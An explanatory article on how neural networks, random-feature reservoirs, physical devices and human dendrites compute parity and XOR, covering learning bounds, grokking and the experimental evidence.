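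## How gradient descent finds the relevant bits in a sparse parity task

Sparse parity is a version of the parity task in which each input consists of n random bits and the correct answer is the parity of only k of them. The network is not told which k. With n = 50 there are about 10¹⁵ possible inputs, so a million training examples cover almost none of them. The network can answer new inputs reliably only if its weights pick out the relevant bits and combine them, so held-out examples are a fair test of whether it has learned to do this.

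For n = 50 and k = 3, there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible sets of relevant bits, and a wrong set gives no hint of the right one. Suppose bits 1, 2 and 3 are relevant and a learner tries bits 1, 2 and 4. With bits coded as +1 and −1, parity is the product of the chosen bits, so the guess times the correct answer is x₁x₂x₄ · x₁x₂x₃ = x₃x₄. This averages to zero, so the guess is right exactly half the time. A set with no correct bits is also right half the time, so a learner cannot get closer by swapping one bit at a time and keeping the swaps that help.

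### Why Gaussian elimination succeeds and averaging struggles

With bits coded as 0 and 1, each example gives an equation for which bits are relevant. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i is relevant and 0 if it is not. The XOR of the sᵢ for all the bits that are 1 in an example must equal its answer. Suppose the examples are 110 → 1, 011 → 1 and 010 → 0. The third gives s₂ = 0. The first gives s₁ XOR s₂ = 1, so s₁ = 1. The second gives s₂ XOR s₃ = 1, so s₃ = 1. The relevant bits are therefore 1 and 3.

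Gaussian elimination is the standard way to combine equations like these until each contains one unknown. For 50 bits, 60 random examples determine every sᵢ with a probability above 99.9%, and the work takes on the order of n³ simple operations. The procedure doesn't use the fact that k is small. A learner that does use it needs fewer examples, because 30 almost always rule out all 19,599 wrong sets. But it has to check the sets one by one, and the number of sets grows as nᵏ.

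Gradient descent uses averages over examples to adjust weights, rather than combining equations. Theorists study such methods through a model called statistical query learning. In this model, the learner does not see individual examples but chooses a function of the input and the answer, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average to within some tolerance τ.

This is slow for parity because the average depends on the relevant set only through the correlation between the learner's function and the parity of that set. Parities of different sets are uncorrelated, so they behave like perpendicular axes, and the squares of a function's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² sets can therefore have a correlation of τ or more. The learner may receive the same reply whichever of the other sets is relevant. With a tolerance of 0.1, one query can single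 out at most 100 of the 19,600 sets, so covering them all takes about 196 queries.

An average over B examples has an error of roughly 1/√B, so the squared tolerance τ² is roughly 1/B. The number of queries times the number of examples per query must therefore be at least about the number of candidate sets, which is of order nᵏ. This bound doesn't depend on any unproven assumption, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the LessWrong post *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted*.

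The bound counts queries rather than training steps, and a gradient step makes one query for every weight. A more precise gradient or a wider network can therefore reduce the number of steps needed. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) shows that a single gradient of a single neuron identifies any parity of k bits if the gradient is precise enough. It also shows that a very wide network can do this in one round, with a tolerance that does not have to shrink as the number of bits grows. For 50 bits and k = 3, the wide network needs 3,675 hidden units.

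### Sixteen architectures, one shape of loss curve

Barak, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested whether ordinary networks come near this limit. In their main experiments every step used fresh random examples, so the networks had nothing to memorize. They trained 16 configurations of four kinds:

| Architecture | How it can compute parity |
|---|---|
| Two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units | Hidden units apply either the ReLU function, which replaces negative totals with 0, or a k-th power |
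| Single neurons with a zigzag or sine-shaped response | The response rises and falls as the number of relevant bits that are on increases |
| A small transformer, the type of network behind language models | An attention layer gathers the bits and a layer of hidden units combines them |
| PolyNets | The output is a product of k weighted sums |

They combined these with n of 30, 40 or 50, k of 2, 3 or 4, batches of 1 to 1,024 examples, three kinds of random starting weights and three loss functions. In every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test examples within 100,000 steps at one or more of the four learning rates tried. The number of steps grew as a power of n, with an exponent that grew with k. The criterion for success is lenient, since most runs could fail even at the best learning rate, but the results do show that success doesn't depend on a special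 architecture.

The loss typically stayed at the level of guessing for a long time, then dropped abruptly to near zero. Barak and colleagues gave several reasons to reject blind search as the explanation, although the shape of the curve suggests that the weights wander until they happen on the right set of bits.

Three observations suggest that gradient descent does not find the relevant bits by blind search. First, the starting weights do not favor functions of a few bits. The chance that random weights lie near a correct solution shrinks exponentially with the number of input bits, n, so blind search should take far longer than the networks took. Second, if every step had the same small chance of success, the most likely finishing time would be the first step, and many runs would end early. No run finished much sooner than the typical one. Third, runs with the same starting weights but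 different training examples finished at similar times, so the starting weights largely determined how long the plateau lasted.

### The signal in the first gradient

Barak and colleagues instead traced the drop to a small bias that is present in the gradient from the first step. The network's output is close to zero at the start, so each hidden weight changes in proportion to the average of the answer times that weight's input, counting only examples where its neuron is on.

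Suppose again that bits 1, 2 and 3 are relevant. For the weight on bit 1, the answer times the input is x₁x₂x₃ · x₁ = x₂x₃, a product of two bits. For the weight on the irrelevant bit 4, it is x₁x₂x₃x₄, a product of four. Whether the neuron is on depends on a weighted sum of all the bits, and this on/off state is more strongly correlated with a product of two bits than with a product of four.

For a neuron with 50 inputs and all weights equal to 1 that is on when more than half of its inputs are +1, the average is about 0.00115 for each relevant weight and −0.00007 for each irrelevant one. The relevant weights therefore move about 16 times as far. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap, because the averages are coefficients in the expansion of the neuron's on-off function into products of its inputs, which exists by O'Donnell's theorem. In general, the relevant averages shrink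 as n^(−(k − 1)/2) and the irrelevant ones as n^(−(k + 1)/2), so the ratio between them grows with n.

In a batch of 32 examples, the random error in such an average is about 0.12, a hundred times the signal, so the signal can't be detected in one step. Over many steps, the errors tend to cancel while the signal adds up. As the relevant weights grow, the neuron's state depends more on the relevant bits, which makes the signal stronger and the growth faster. This explains the long plateau and its sudden end. The size of the signal also explains how many examples training needs, since detecting a signal of size n^(−(k−1)/2) takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. The statistical query bound gives the same figure for one neuron, which makes n queries per step.

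Barak and colleagues proved that training succeeds for two-layer networks with very large batches. They also analyzed a simplified PolyNet, in which each factor receives its own block of inputs containing one relevant bit. Many of their experiments used small batches. The proof for two-layer networks supports the explanation in those cases but does not establish it.

Learning can be this slow even without the bad local minima that worried early XOR researchers. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) considers parity of all n bits in a tree-shaped network that can place a small XOR table at each of its n − 1 nodes. No spurious local minimum obstructs learning in this network. But from a certain half-learned state, the loss along any downhill path at first falls no faster than the n/2-th power of the distance moved. With 50 bits and a move of 0.1, the loss falls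 by about 10⁻²⁵.

### Measuring progress during the plateau

Accuracy stays near 50% during the plateau because the 47 irrelevant weights, though individually no larger than the relevant ones, together contribute more to each neuron's weighted sum. To detect progress before accuracy rises, Barak and colleagues measured the largest change in any single weight from its starting value. An experimenter can compute this without knowing which bits are relevant.

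On the parity task, this measure rose steadily while the loss was flat. In a comparison run trained on random answers, there was nothing to learn, and the weights moved only through random errors that partly cancel. The measure differed between the two cases long before accuracy did. This is good evidence against blind search, which would not produce such a steady rise. However, the measure was chosen from an analysis of this particular task, and it is unclear which quantity would reveal progress on a task whose mechanism nobody has worked out.

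### Learned features and fixed features

The mechanism depends on the hidden weights changing, so it is absent in models that keep their hidden features fixed and train only the readout. A very wide network whose weights barely move from their starting values behaves similarly, and theorists describe it with a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel.

Models with fixed features are also limited because the candidate parities are perpendicular to one another, as in the statistical query argument. A readout from D fixed features can produce only functions in a D-dimensional space. For three-bit parities among 50 bits, that space captures at most a fraction D/19,600 of the variance, averaged over all the candidate sets. With 1,000 fixed features, that is about 5%. In the experiments above, 10 hidden units were enough for a network that learned its features. Fixed features can still do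 well when there are few inputs, as with the random layers in the next section.

*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) proves that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the XOR of two bits among d from about d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, when ordinary gradient descent on small batches trains both layers together. Earlier work had established that the neural tangent kernel needs on the order of d² examples for the same task.

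The network's solution has the form |x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|, where x₁ and x₂ are the two relevant bits, coded as ±1. The first term is nonzero only when the bits differ and the second only when they match, so the result is 2 when they differ and −2 when they match. A pair of ReLU units computes each absolute value, so four kinds of hidden neuron are enough, one for each combination of the two bits.

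Training reaches this solution in two phases. In the first, the network's output is so small that the neurons develop almost independently. A neuron with a positive output weight grows along the difference direction, and one with a negative output weight grows along the sum direction. For d = 1,000, a random neuron has about 3% of its length in the useful direction. This component grows exponentially, so the number of steps needed rises only with the logarithm of d. By the end of this phase, at least a tenth of the neurons serve each of the four patterns.

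In the second phase these neurons outgrow the rest. A neuron's output weight grows along with its hidden weights, and each speeds up the other. Neurons for the pattern with the largest remaining error grow fastest, which evens out the error across the four patterns. Glasgow notes that the proof would fail if the output weights stayed fixed, because without this feedback the useless neurons might grow as fast as the useful ones.

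The theorem holds for sufficiently large d, and each batch must contain somewhat more than d fresh examples. In principle, the problem can be solved with far fewer than d examples. For d = 1,000, checking all 499,500 pairs of coordinates against a few dozen examples would identify the right pair. Glasgow calls the result near-optimal only among learners that would behave the same way if the whole input space were rotated. Random starting weights make the network such a learner, so it cannot use the fact that the answer depends on two individual coordinates.

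For longer parities, Abbe and colleagues have conjectured that ordinary networks need about n to the power k − 1 examples, while kernel methods need nᵏ. The next table shows how the number of examples grows, leaving out constant factors and, in the last two rows, logarithms:

| Method | Two relevant bits | Three relevant bits |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every candidate set | log n | log n |
| Gaussian elimination | n | n |
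| Network that learns its features | n (proved) | n² (conjectured) |
| Fixed features | n² | n³ |

Checking every set of k bits takes few examples but a lot of computation. Learning features saves a network one factor of n, but the resources it needs still grow steeply with k.

### Grokking on a fixed set of examples

A network that trains repeatedly on a limited set of examples can show a different kind of delay, called grokking. It soon gets all the training examples right while its accuracy on new ones stays at chance, and much later it begins to answer those correctly too. In the experiments with fresh examples, by contrast, the training loss itself stayed flat.

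*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) studied grokking on parity of 3 bits among 40. The researchers trained networks with 1,000 hidden ReLU neurons on 1,000 examples and tested them on 100 others. Training included weight decay, a penalty that pushes all weights toward zero. There are 9,880 possible sets of 3 bits, and 1,000 examples are far more than enough to identify the right one, so the delay in generalizing does not come from a shortage of information.

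The necessary neurons were found by removing neurons in order of the size of their incoming weights, smallest first, for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. Before the transition, a large part of the network was necessary. At the transition, the number of necessary neurons fell by orders of magnitude, and the five trained networks ended with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8.

They then traced these final neurons back through training. The neurons' weights were about as large as those of other neurons until slightly before the transition, when they began to grow rapidly while the others decayed. From the transition on, this small group alone reproduced the full network's predictions, and the remaining neurons reproduced them less and less. The same pattern appeared when weight decay was ten times weaker and when the parity depended on four bits.

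There is strong evidence that a small subnetwork controls the answers after grokking, because the predictions survive the removal of nearly everything else. The evidence on why the transition happens is weaker. Merrill and colleagues think the growth of the subnetwork's neurons probably causes it, but they identified those neurons from the finished network. Blocking their growth in an otherwise identical run would be a more direct test.

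The number of neurons in the group suggests how it computes parity. Eight neurons can compute the parity of three bits by detecting one pattern each, and Merrill and colleagues constructed a variant with six. A four-neuron solution uses only the sum of the three bits, in effect counting them, but none of their networks learned it. The 1985 network of Rumelhart and colleagues, which had only four hidden units, did count, which fits the idea that the size of the hidden layer influences which code emerges. However, the 2023 networks are known to match the pattern-detecting solution only in their number of neurons, and Merrill and colleagues offered that explanation as speculation.

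The large early network is also more than a lookup table. In a separate experiment, Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer on a table of sums. Before grokking, it got some unseen sums right, and the fraction it got right was about the same as the fraction whose reversed version (b + a for a + b) was in the training set.

*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) uses the same task to study the delay and proposes shortening it by rescaling the gradient so that learning proceeds at the same speed in all the gradient's main directions. Its tests include 2 relevant bits among 400, 3 among 100 and 4 among 50, which give between 79,800 and 230,300 possible sets of relevant bits.

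### Transformers and step-by-step answers

A transformer receives the bits as a sequence, so it must also learn which positions to attend to. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), which separates changes in the representation from changes in the readout during grokking, trains a transformer on the parity of 3 bits among 40, following the design of Barak and colleagues. An extra position at the start of the sequence collects information from all the bit positions through 128 attention heads, and a layer of 1,024 hidden units then processes the result. The attention heads can select the relevant positions, and the nonlinear hidden units can compute the product of those bits. The statistical query argument still applies, because presenting the bits as a sequence does not make the relevant set any easier to detect from averages.

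Step-by-step reasoning makes parity easier to learn by changing the task. A network can write out intermediate results before the final answer, and it can also be given the correct ones during training. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), which trains models with part of a worked solution already filled in, discusses why this helps with parity. If one of three relevant bits is already revealed, the network only has to learn a two-bit parity. For a sequence of length L, that takes about L examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, rather than the L² conjectured for three bits.

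Intermediate results shrink the search considerably, even with only three relevant bits among 50. If the training data include the XOR of the first two relevant bits, the learner can search 1,225 pairs to find those two, then search the remaining 48 bits for the third. Without that intermediate result, it has to search 19,600 triples. This is consistent with the statistical query bound, because averages involving the intermediate result give information about the relevant bits that averages involving only the final answer do not. A correct answer from a model that reasons in steps is therefore weak evidence that it could compute the same parity in a single pass.

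### Is noisy parity still hard?

Gaussian elimination fails when some of the answers are wrong. If each equation is right 90% of the time, a combination of 10 equations is right about 55% of the time and a combination of 25 about 50.2%. Wrong answers affect averages much less. Flipping 10% of the answers at random shrinks every correlation by 20% but leaves their order unchanged, so a learner needs only about 1.6 times as many examples. For a small fixed k, checking every set of k bits still works, in time of order nᵏ.

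The problem is hard when any number of the n bits may be relevant. This version, called learning parity with noise, has no known efficient algorithm, and some cryptographic systems rely on its difficulty. Its hardness is a conjecture about all algorithms, whereas the statistical query bound covers only those that work by averaging over examples. The conjecture was still a working assumption in August 2026, when *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) based a hardness proof on the assumption that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random relevant set with a constant chance of success. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) also describes the problem as apparently hard, and notes that it becomes easier when only a few bits are relevant.

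Some special inputs are exceptions. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) constructs noisy parity equations that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve, although a widely used heuristic suggests they should take exponential time. These equations are deliberately structured and lack the symmetry that the formal version of the heuristic requires, so the algorithm is not evidence against the conjecture for random inputs.

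In November 2026, Anthropic found a new theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, whose security rests on a problem related to noisy parity, in which the noisy equations use arithmetic modulo a number larger than 2. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the attack would need a quantum computer with many more atoms than the observable universe. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* adds that faster attacks were already known and were also impossible in practice. Neither account mentions any consequence for noisy parity.

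## XOR in random layers, physical devices and single neurons

Fixed random features are of little use for finding three relevant bits among 50, but XOR of two bits has only four input patterns. A hidden layer with fixed random weights can usually solve this smaller problem, and only the readout needs training.

### Three random units and four patterns

Suppose that two bits feed three hidden units with the same logistic function as the 1985 networks. The weights and biases are arbitrary, and training never changes them:

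- Unit A has the total 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.
- Unit B has the total −2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1.
- Unit C has the total −x₁ − 2x₂ + 1.

The table shows the units' outputs and a weighted sum that a trained readout could use:

| Input | A | B | C | −4A − 3B − 6C | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.73 | −7.06 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.27 | −6.56 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 | −6.73 | 1 |
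| (1, 1) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.12 | −7.17 | 0 |

A threshold of −6.9 on the weighted sum gives XOR, although none of the three units computes XOR or AND.

The four input patterns are the corners of a square, so if each hidden unit only took a weighted sum, the four hidden codes would lie in one plane. The logistic function bends that plane, and the codes become the corners of an irregular tetrahedron. The readout has four adjustable numbers, three weights and a threshold, to fit four patterns. As long as the four codes do not share a plane, it can produce any four outputs. The same three hidden units therefore support all 16 functions of two bits, including XOR and its negation, which a single unit cannot compute from the bits themselves.

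A unit's bending can be measured as the sum of its outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) minus the sum of its outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0). This difference is zero for any weighted sum of the inputs. It is −0.16 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.08 for C, so every unit contains some interaction between the bits.

Random weights fail only by coincidence, for example when two of the three units have identical weights. But very small weights make XOR hard to read out in practice, because the logistic function is almost linear near zero. Dividing all the weights and biases by ten cuts B's interaction from 0.36 to 0.001. A readout could still compute XOR, but it would need very large weights, and slight noise in the hidden units would make its output wrong.

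Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers estimated that a small network rarely computes XOR when all its weights are random, so a random hidden layer usually needs a trained readout. Training that readout amounts to solving four equations. A linear readout that computes XOR from a hidden layer is therefore not evidence that training shaped the layer. Groups of neurons in the brain may also mix their inputs at random, and even a language model with shuffled weights can pass this kind of test.

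This method works because the truth table is small. There are 2ⁿ patterns of n bits, and a random layer needs up to 2ⁿ − 1 units before a readout can assign any chosen output to each pattern. That is 7 units for three bits, 255 for eight and about 10¹⁵ for 50.

### Reservoir computing and the temporal XOR task

Reservoir computing applies the same idea to inputs that arrive one after another. The reservoir is a fixed system whose state depends on the current input and its previous state. It may be a simulated network with random connections or a physical object. The experimenter feeds in a sequence, records measurements of the state at each step, and trains only a linear readout on them, often by linear regression. This suits hardware because training doesn't require changing the inside of the device.

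The usual XOR test for a reservoir is temporal XOR. At each step, the readout must give the XOR of the current and previous bits from the present state alone, so the reservoir must retain the previous bit and combine it nonlinearly with the current one. Suppose its state is the current bit plus half the previous state. This sum depends on earlier bits but contains no products of bits, so a linear readout cannot get XOR from it. The square of the sum does contain the product of the last two bits.

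The square can come from the readout instead of the reservoir. The quantum optical reservoir in *Gaussian states of continuous-variable quantum systems provide universal and versatile reservoir computing* (2020) has linear dynamics, so the average state that the readout receives contains no products of inputs from different times. A polynomial readout of degree 2 or more can still solve temporal XOR. Parity over more bits needs a higher degree, as Minsky and Papert's proof would suggest. Solving XOR this way shows that the reservoir has memory, but the readout computes the interaction between inputs.

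*A Microring as a Reservoir Computing Node* (2022) uses different tasks to test separately for memory and nonlinearity. The reservoir is a small ring-shaped light guide, and the readout is a form of linear regression. When two bits arrive at different times, AND and OR need only memory, whereas XOR also needs nonlinearity. The experimenters can give the earlier bit directly to the regression as well. If a system that fails at XOR on its own succeeds with this help, it lacks memory, and if it still fails, it lacks nonlinearity.

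*Reservoir Computing Benchmarks* (2024), a critical review, describes XOR as a family of tasks without a common goal. In an early version, the reservoir was a bucket of water that received both inputs at once. Reading the answer from the water took a lot of post-processing, and any nonlinear step in it could have supplied part of the interaction between the inputs. Other versions use two consecutive bits, or two bits followed by a long delay. *Spin waves propagating through a stripe magnetic domain structure* (2021) scores the reservoir by the longest gap between the two bits at which a readout of 72 measurements still gets every answer right.

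### What a reservoir's score means

*Experimental memory control in continuous variable optical quantum reservoir computing* (2025) reports results on temporal XOR from an optical setup whose memory the researchers could adjust through a phase of the light. A readout trained by linear regression on the measured quantities reached 98 ± 1% accuracy on a new test sequence after only 70 training steps, at a realistic level of noise.

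With random bits, a readout with no interaction between them could reach at most 75%, so something before the regression must have combined the bits. We can't tell from the score whether this happened in the light itself, in the experimenters' encoding of the bits, or in the measurement. The score also doesn't show generalization in the usual sense, because each of the four possible pairs appears about 17 times in 70 random bits, so the readout was fitted on every case before the test. The new sequence tests whether noise and traces of older bits disturb the answer.

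A larger data set does not necessarily change this. *Spatiotemporal computing for temporal nonlinear tasks using few-mode fiber and SOA nonlinearity* (2026) describes a system that sends 7-bit sequences through an optical fiber and an optical amplifier. Its tasks are two XORs of bits at different distances and the parity of the last three bits. The data consist of 1,500 sequences for training, 500 for choosing settings and 5,000 for testing. But there are only 128 different 7-bit sequences, so each occurs about 12 times in training, and practically every test sequence repeats a training sequence. The readout uses nine samples of a recorded waveform. If the system no longer retains the first four bits, the parity task has only eight patterns to tell apart, and nine samples could be enough to separate them in any way, as three units were for four patterns.

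Choosing the reservoir also involves a search. *QRC-Lab* (2026), a teaching toolbox for quantum reservoirs, uses temporal parity as its example of a nonlinear task that a fixed system makes solvable by a linear readout. When parity proves too difficult, the toolbox has users add measurements, make the input encoding more nonlinear, or mix the reservoir more strongly. The reservoir stays fixed while the readout is trained, but a person has already selected it for succeeding at parity.

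Failures can be more informative than successes. *Gaussian quantum reservoir computing with a hybrid cavity magnomechanical system* (2026) tests how well a simulated reservoir can recall an earlier input, square an earlier input, and compute parity. The reservoir has strong memory but weaker nonlinear processing, and parity is the most demanding of the three tasks. Because the tasks require different abilities, comparing the scores shows where the reservoir is weak, which a single XOR score could not do.

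### Training simulated oscillators to compute XOR

Some recent hardware proposals also train the connections inside the device. Gaspari, Avriller and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromorphic computing with optomechanical oscillators*, simulated a network of tiny mechanical parts, such as drum-like membranes, kept vibrating by light or microwaves. They estimated from published measurements of silicon nitride drums that building it should be feasible.

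The network has five oscillators: two for the inputs, two hidden and one for the output. Each represents a value by its phase, or position in the cycle of vibration, with −90° for 0 and +90° for 1. A strong drive holds the input oscillators at the phases for their values. The other three influence one another until they settle, and the output oscillator's final phase is the answer.

The nonlinearity comes from the physical interaction between oscillators. An oscillator with phase φⱼ changes the phase φᵢ of another at a rate proportional to cos(φⱼ − φᵢ). When φⱼ is an input held at +90° or −90°, this cosine equals sin φᵢ or −sin φᵢ. The input's effect is therefore multiplied by sin φᵢ, and the other input also influences φᵢ.

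Training adjusted 15 numbers: nine coupling strengths, and the strength and phase of the drive on each of the three free oscillators. Gaspari and colleagues computed the adjustments by differentiating through the simulation on a conventional computer. Two known methods for training a physical system through its own dynamics do not work here. One of them requires the forces to come from a single energy function, which the cosine coupling rules out.

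At first the trained networks often gave correct answers only in narrow regions around the exact inputs, so Gaspari and colleagues added 16 slightly shifted patterns to the original four to allow for errors of about 5%. Only four of slightly more than 100 runs from different random starting values brought the error below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2. Rumelhart and colleagues, by comparison, had two failures in hundreds of runs.

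The two best networks computed XOR when the three free oscillators started from a fixed phase. From random starting phases, one still gave consistent answers to all four patterns, but the other became unreliable for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Gaspari and colleagues found no solution when they tried to train over many starting phases at once.

In both trained networks, every free oscillator has nearly equal couplings to the two inputs, such as 0.68 and 0.69, or 0.74 and 0.78. The patterns (0, 1) and (1, 0) therefore have nearly the same effect, and the networks respond to how many inputs are on, much like the parity network of 1985. In the less reliable network, one hidden oscillator has couplings of 0.00 to both inputs, so only the other hidden oscillator and the output oscillator receive the inputs directly.

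This success shows that five such oscillators can compute XOR with some setting of the 15 numbers. It is weaker evidence that larger networks of this type would be practical, because most runs failed even on four patterns. Gaspari and colleagues also found the training computationally demanding at this size.

### Magnetic junctions that answer by timing

In *Biologically Realistic Dynamics for Nonlinear Classification in CMOS+X Neurons*, Louis, Bradley and colleagues (2026) ran circuit simulations of another kind of artificial neuron. Each neuron is a transistor in series with a magnetic tunnel junction, whose electrical resistance depends on the direction of magnetization in one of its layers. A large enough current turns the magnetization, and the neuron produces a brief voltage spike.

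Two input neurons feed two middle neurons, which connect to one output neuron, and another neuron supplies a constant signal. The time of the output spike encodes the answer, with 2 nanoseconds for 0 and 2.5 for 1. Training reduced the squared difference between the actual and desired spike times by adjusting the gains of the amplifiers that connect the neurons.

The junctions supplied three kinds of behavior that a weighted sum lacks. They fire only above a threshold, they fire later when the current is only just above it, and for a short time after a spike they cannot fire again. The simulated signals show how these produce the answers:

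| Input | Middle neurons that fire | What happens at the output neuron |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | one, promptly | spikes at 2 ns |
| (1, 0) | the same one, but later, because its current is closer to the threshold | spikes at 2.5 ns |
| (0, 1) | both | the first signal triggers a spike at 2.5 ns, and the second arrives too soon to trigger another |
| (1, 1) | a response similar to (0, 0) | spikes at 2 ns |

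The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same output in different ways, so correct outputs alone would not reveal the mechanism. Louis and colleagues inferred the role of each kind of behavior from the simulated signals. Repeating the simulation with one behavior switched off at a time would better test whether XOR needs all three.

Both networks have trained connections and a hidden layer, so their success on XOR is unsurprising in principle. It shows that the physical effect is nonlinear enough to replace a mathematical activation function, but not how fast the networks are, how much energy they use, how well they tolerate manufacturing errors or how they perform on larger tasks.

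### Dendritic spikes that shrink with stronger input

A single unit could compute XOR without a hidden layer if its response rose and then fell as its input increased. The sum x₁ + x₂ is 0, 1 or 2, so the unit would need to respond strongly to 1 and weakly to 0 and 2. The threshold units in earlier sections cannot do this, because more input never lowers their output. The neuron-like laser in *Neuron Surface Emitting Laser (NeuronSEL)* (2026) behaves like a threshold unit. Two electrical pulses, each too weak to trigger a spike alone, make it spike only when they coincide, so it computes AND.

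Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, found a response in human brain tissue that rises and then falls. They used slices of tissue that surgeons had removed from epilepsy and tumor patients. They studied pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, whose long branches, or dendrites, receive signals from other neurons. The researchers injected current into a dendrite through a fine electrode and recorded the voltage there and at the cell body.

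Ordinary nerve spikes have nearly the same height however strong the stimulus is. The dendritic spikes were tallest when the current just reached the threshold, and they shrank as the current increased. In 12 dendrites, the height fell roughly exponentially with a decay constant of 0.39 times the threshold current. On that curve, a current 20% above the threshold gives a spike about 60% of full height, and twice the threshold current gives about 8%. Drugs that block calcium channels abolished the dendritic spikes, but a drug that blocks sodium channels did not.

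The dendrite could compute XOR if two inputs each delivered 1.1 times the threshold current and the currents added up. One input alone would give a spike of 77% of full height, and both together, at 2.2 times the threshold, would give one of 5%. If each input instead delivered 0.6 times the threshold, neither would cause a spike alone, but both together would give one of 60%, which is closer to AND. With three inputs of 1.1 times the threshold each, the dendrite would respond when exactly one is on but not when all three are, so it would not compute parity.

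### Which part Gidon and colleagues recorded

The shrinking spike was recorded in living tissue, but the XOR computation comes from a model. In the experiments, one electrode delivered a single current of varying strength. Gidon and colleagues then built a computer model of a neuron with the measured spike behavior and gave it two groups of 25 excitatory synapses. Activating either group alone triggered a tall dendritic spike, and activating both triggered a much smaller one. Adding 20 inhibitory synapses while both groups were active restored the tall spike by reducing the excess input.

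The result of an XOR computed in a dendrite also has to reach the cell body to affect the neuron's output. In 20 of 37 cells, the dendritic spikes did not trigger a spike there. Of 12 cells whose repeated dendritic spikes did, four fired less at the cell body as the dendritic current increased, as XOR would require. Gidon and colleagues proposed a logical scheme in which the dendrite computes XOR and the cell body computes OR. A later review, *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, also attributes both operations to their model.

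Engineers have since copied the dendrite in electronics. *Single organic electrochemical neuron capable of anticoincidence detection* describes an artificial neuron in which one transistor acts as the dendrite, with a response that peaks at an intermediate input, and another circuit acts as the cell body and applies a threshold. *Ovonic switches enable energy-efficient dendrite-like computing* (2025) describes two XOR stages in a row that combine two excitatory inputs and an inhibitory one. The paper treats the effect of inhibition as demonstrated in human neurons, but Gidon and colleagues found it in a simulation. These devices show that a component with a peaked response can compute XOR, but they are not evidence about what real neurons do.

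### Later evidence for and against XOR in dendrites

Magó, Kis and colleagues (2021), in *Distinct dendritic Ca²⁺ spike forms produce opposing input-output transformations*, found similar spikes in neurons of the rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. These spikes also shrank with stronger current, with a decay constant of 0.47, compared with 0.39 in human cells. In six of 12 dendrites, stronger current made the dendritic spikes less likely to trigger a spike at the cell body. Magó and colleagues could also evoke spikes of this type by stimulating synapses with light, so the spikes do not require injected current. They did not test two separate inputs for XOR, but their result confirms the basic response in another laboratory and shows that it is not unique to humans.

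*Geometrical determinant of nonlinear synaptic integration in human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Yoon, 2024) reported evidence against the XOR claim. Yoon recorded from 172 human neurons of the same cortical layers and used light to activate up to 35 synapses at once on a single dendritic branch. The combined response was larger than the sum of the synapses' separate effects. Yoon found no XOR-like response at the cell body when activating synapses on the far branches that Gidon and colleagues had modeled.

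The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Yoon stimulated synapses and recorded at the cell body, whereas Gidon and colleagues injected current into the dendrite and recorded the shrinking spikes there. Yoon's method could miss spikes that stay in the dendrite. But neurons normally receive input through synapses, and their output starts near the cell body, so Yoon's test is closer to what the claim about single neurons requires. The review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* also finds the evidence on human dendrites mixed. It cites a study by Gooch and colleagues in which strong dendritic responses were similar in humans and rodents, and it calls for further research.

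The timing of the inputs may explain part of the disagreement. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, put the spike that Gidon and colleagues measured into models of three human neurons and let many synapses fire at random times for most of a second. One group of synapses made the cell body fire. Two groups together held the dendrite at a high voltage, where further calcium spikes were small. This voltage also spread to the cell body and kept it from firing, so the whole neuron gave an XOR-like output. The pattern appeared in at least 18 of 20 repetitions under each condition they tested this way.

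When all the synapses in a group fired at the same moment, the voltage fell back too quickly and the XOR pattern disappeared. Yoon also activated synapses simultaneously, which may explain the negative result. The model's behavior also depends on input strength. With 140 active synapses, the cell body could fire when each synapse received 10 signals per second, but not when each received 40. Li and colleagues note that the full effect still needs testing in real neurons. The most direct test would drive two groups of synapses with irregular, sustained input, separately and together, and record whether the cell body falls silent only when both are active.

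## How prefrontal cortex activity changes while monkeys learn an XOR rule

Even if no single dendrite computes XOR, a group of neurons can represent it jointly. To test for this, experimenters record many neurons while an animal sees every combination of two stimuli, then train a linear readout on the firing rates, much like a linear probe on an artificial network. Much of this work concerns the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps animals follow rules and switch between them.

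### Neurons that respond to combinations

Suppose that an animal sees a color, blue or green, and a shape, square or diamond. Three imaginary neurons might respond to the four combinations with these firing rates, in spikes per second:

| Neuron | Blue square | Blue diamond | Green square | Green diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

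Neuron A responds only to color. Neuron B responds to both features. Blue adds 10 to its firing rate whatever the shape, and a square adds 5 whatever the color. Neuron C fires strongly only for blue squares. Adding a color effect to a shape effect can't produce its firing rates for the four combinations of color and shape, so it has nonlinear mixed selectivity.

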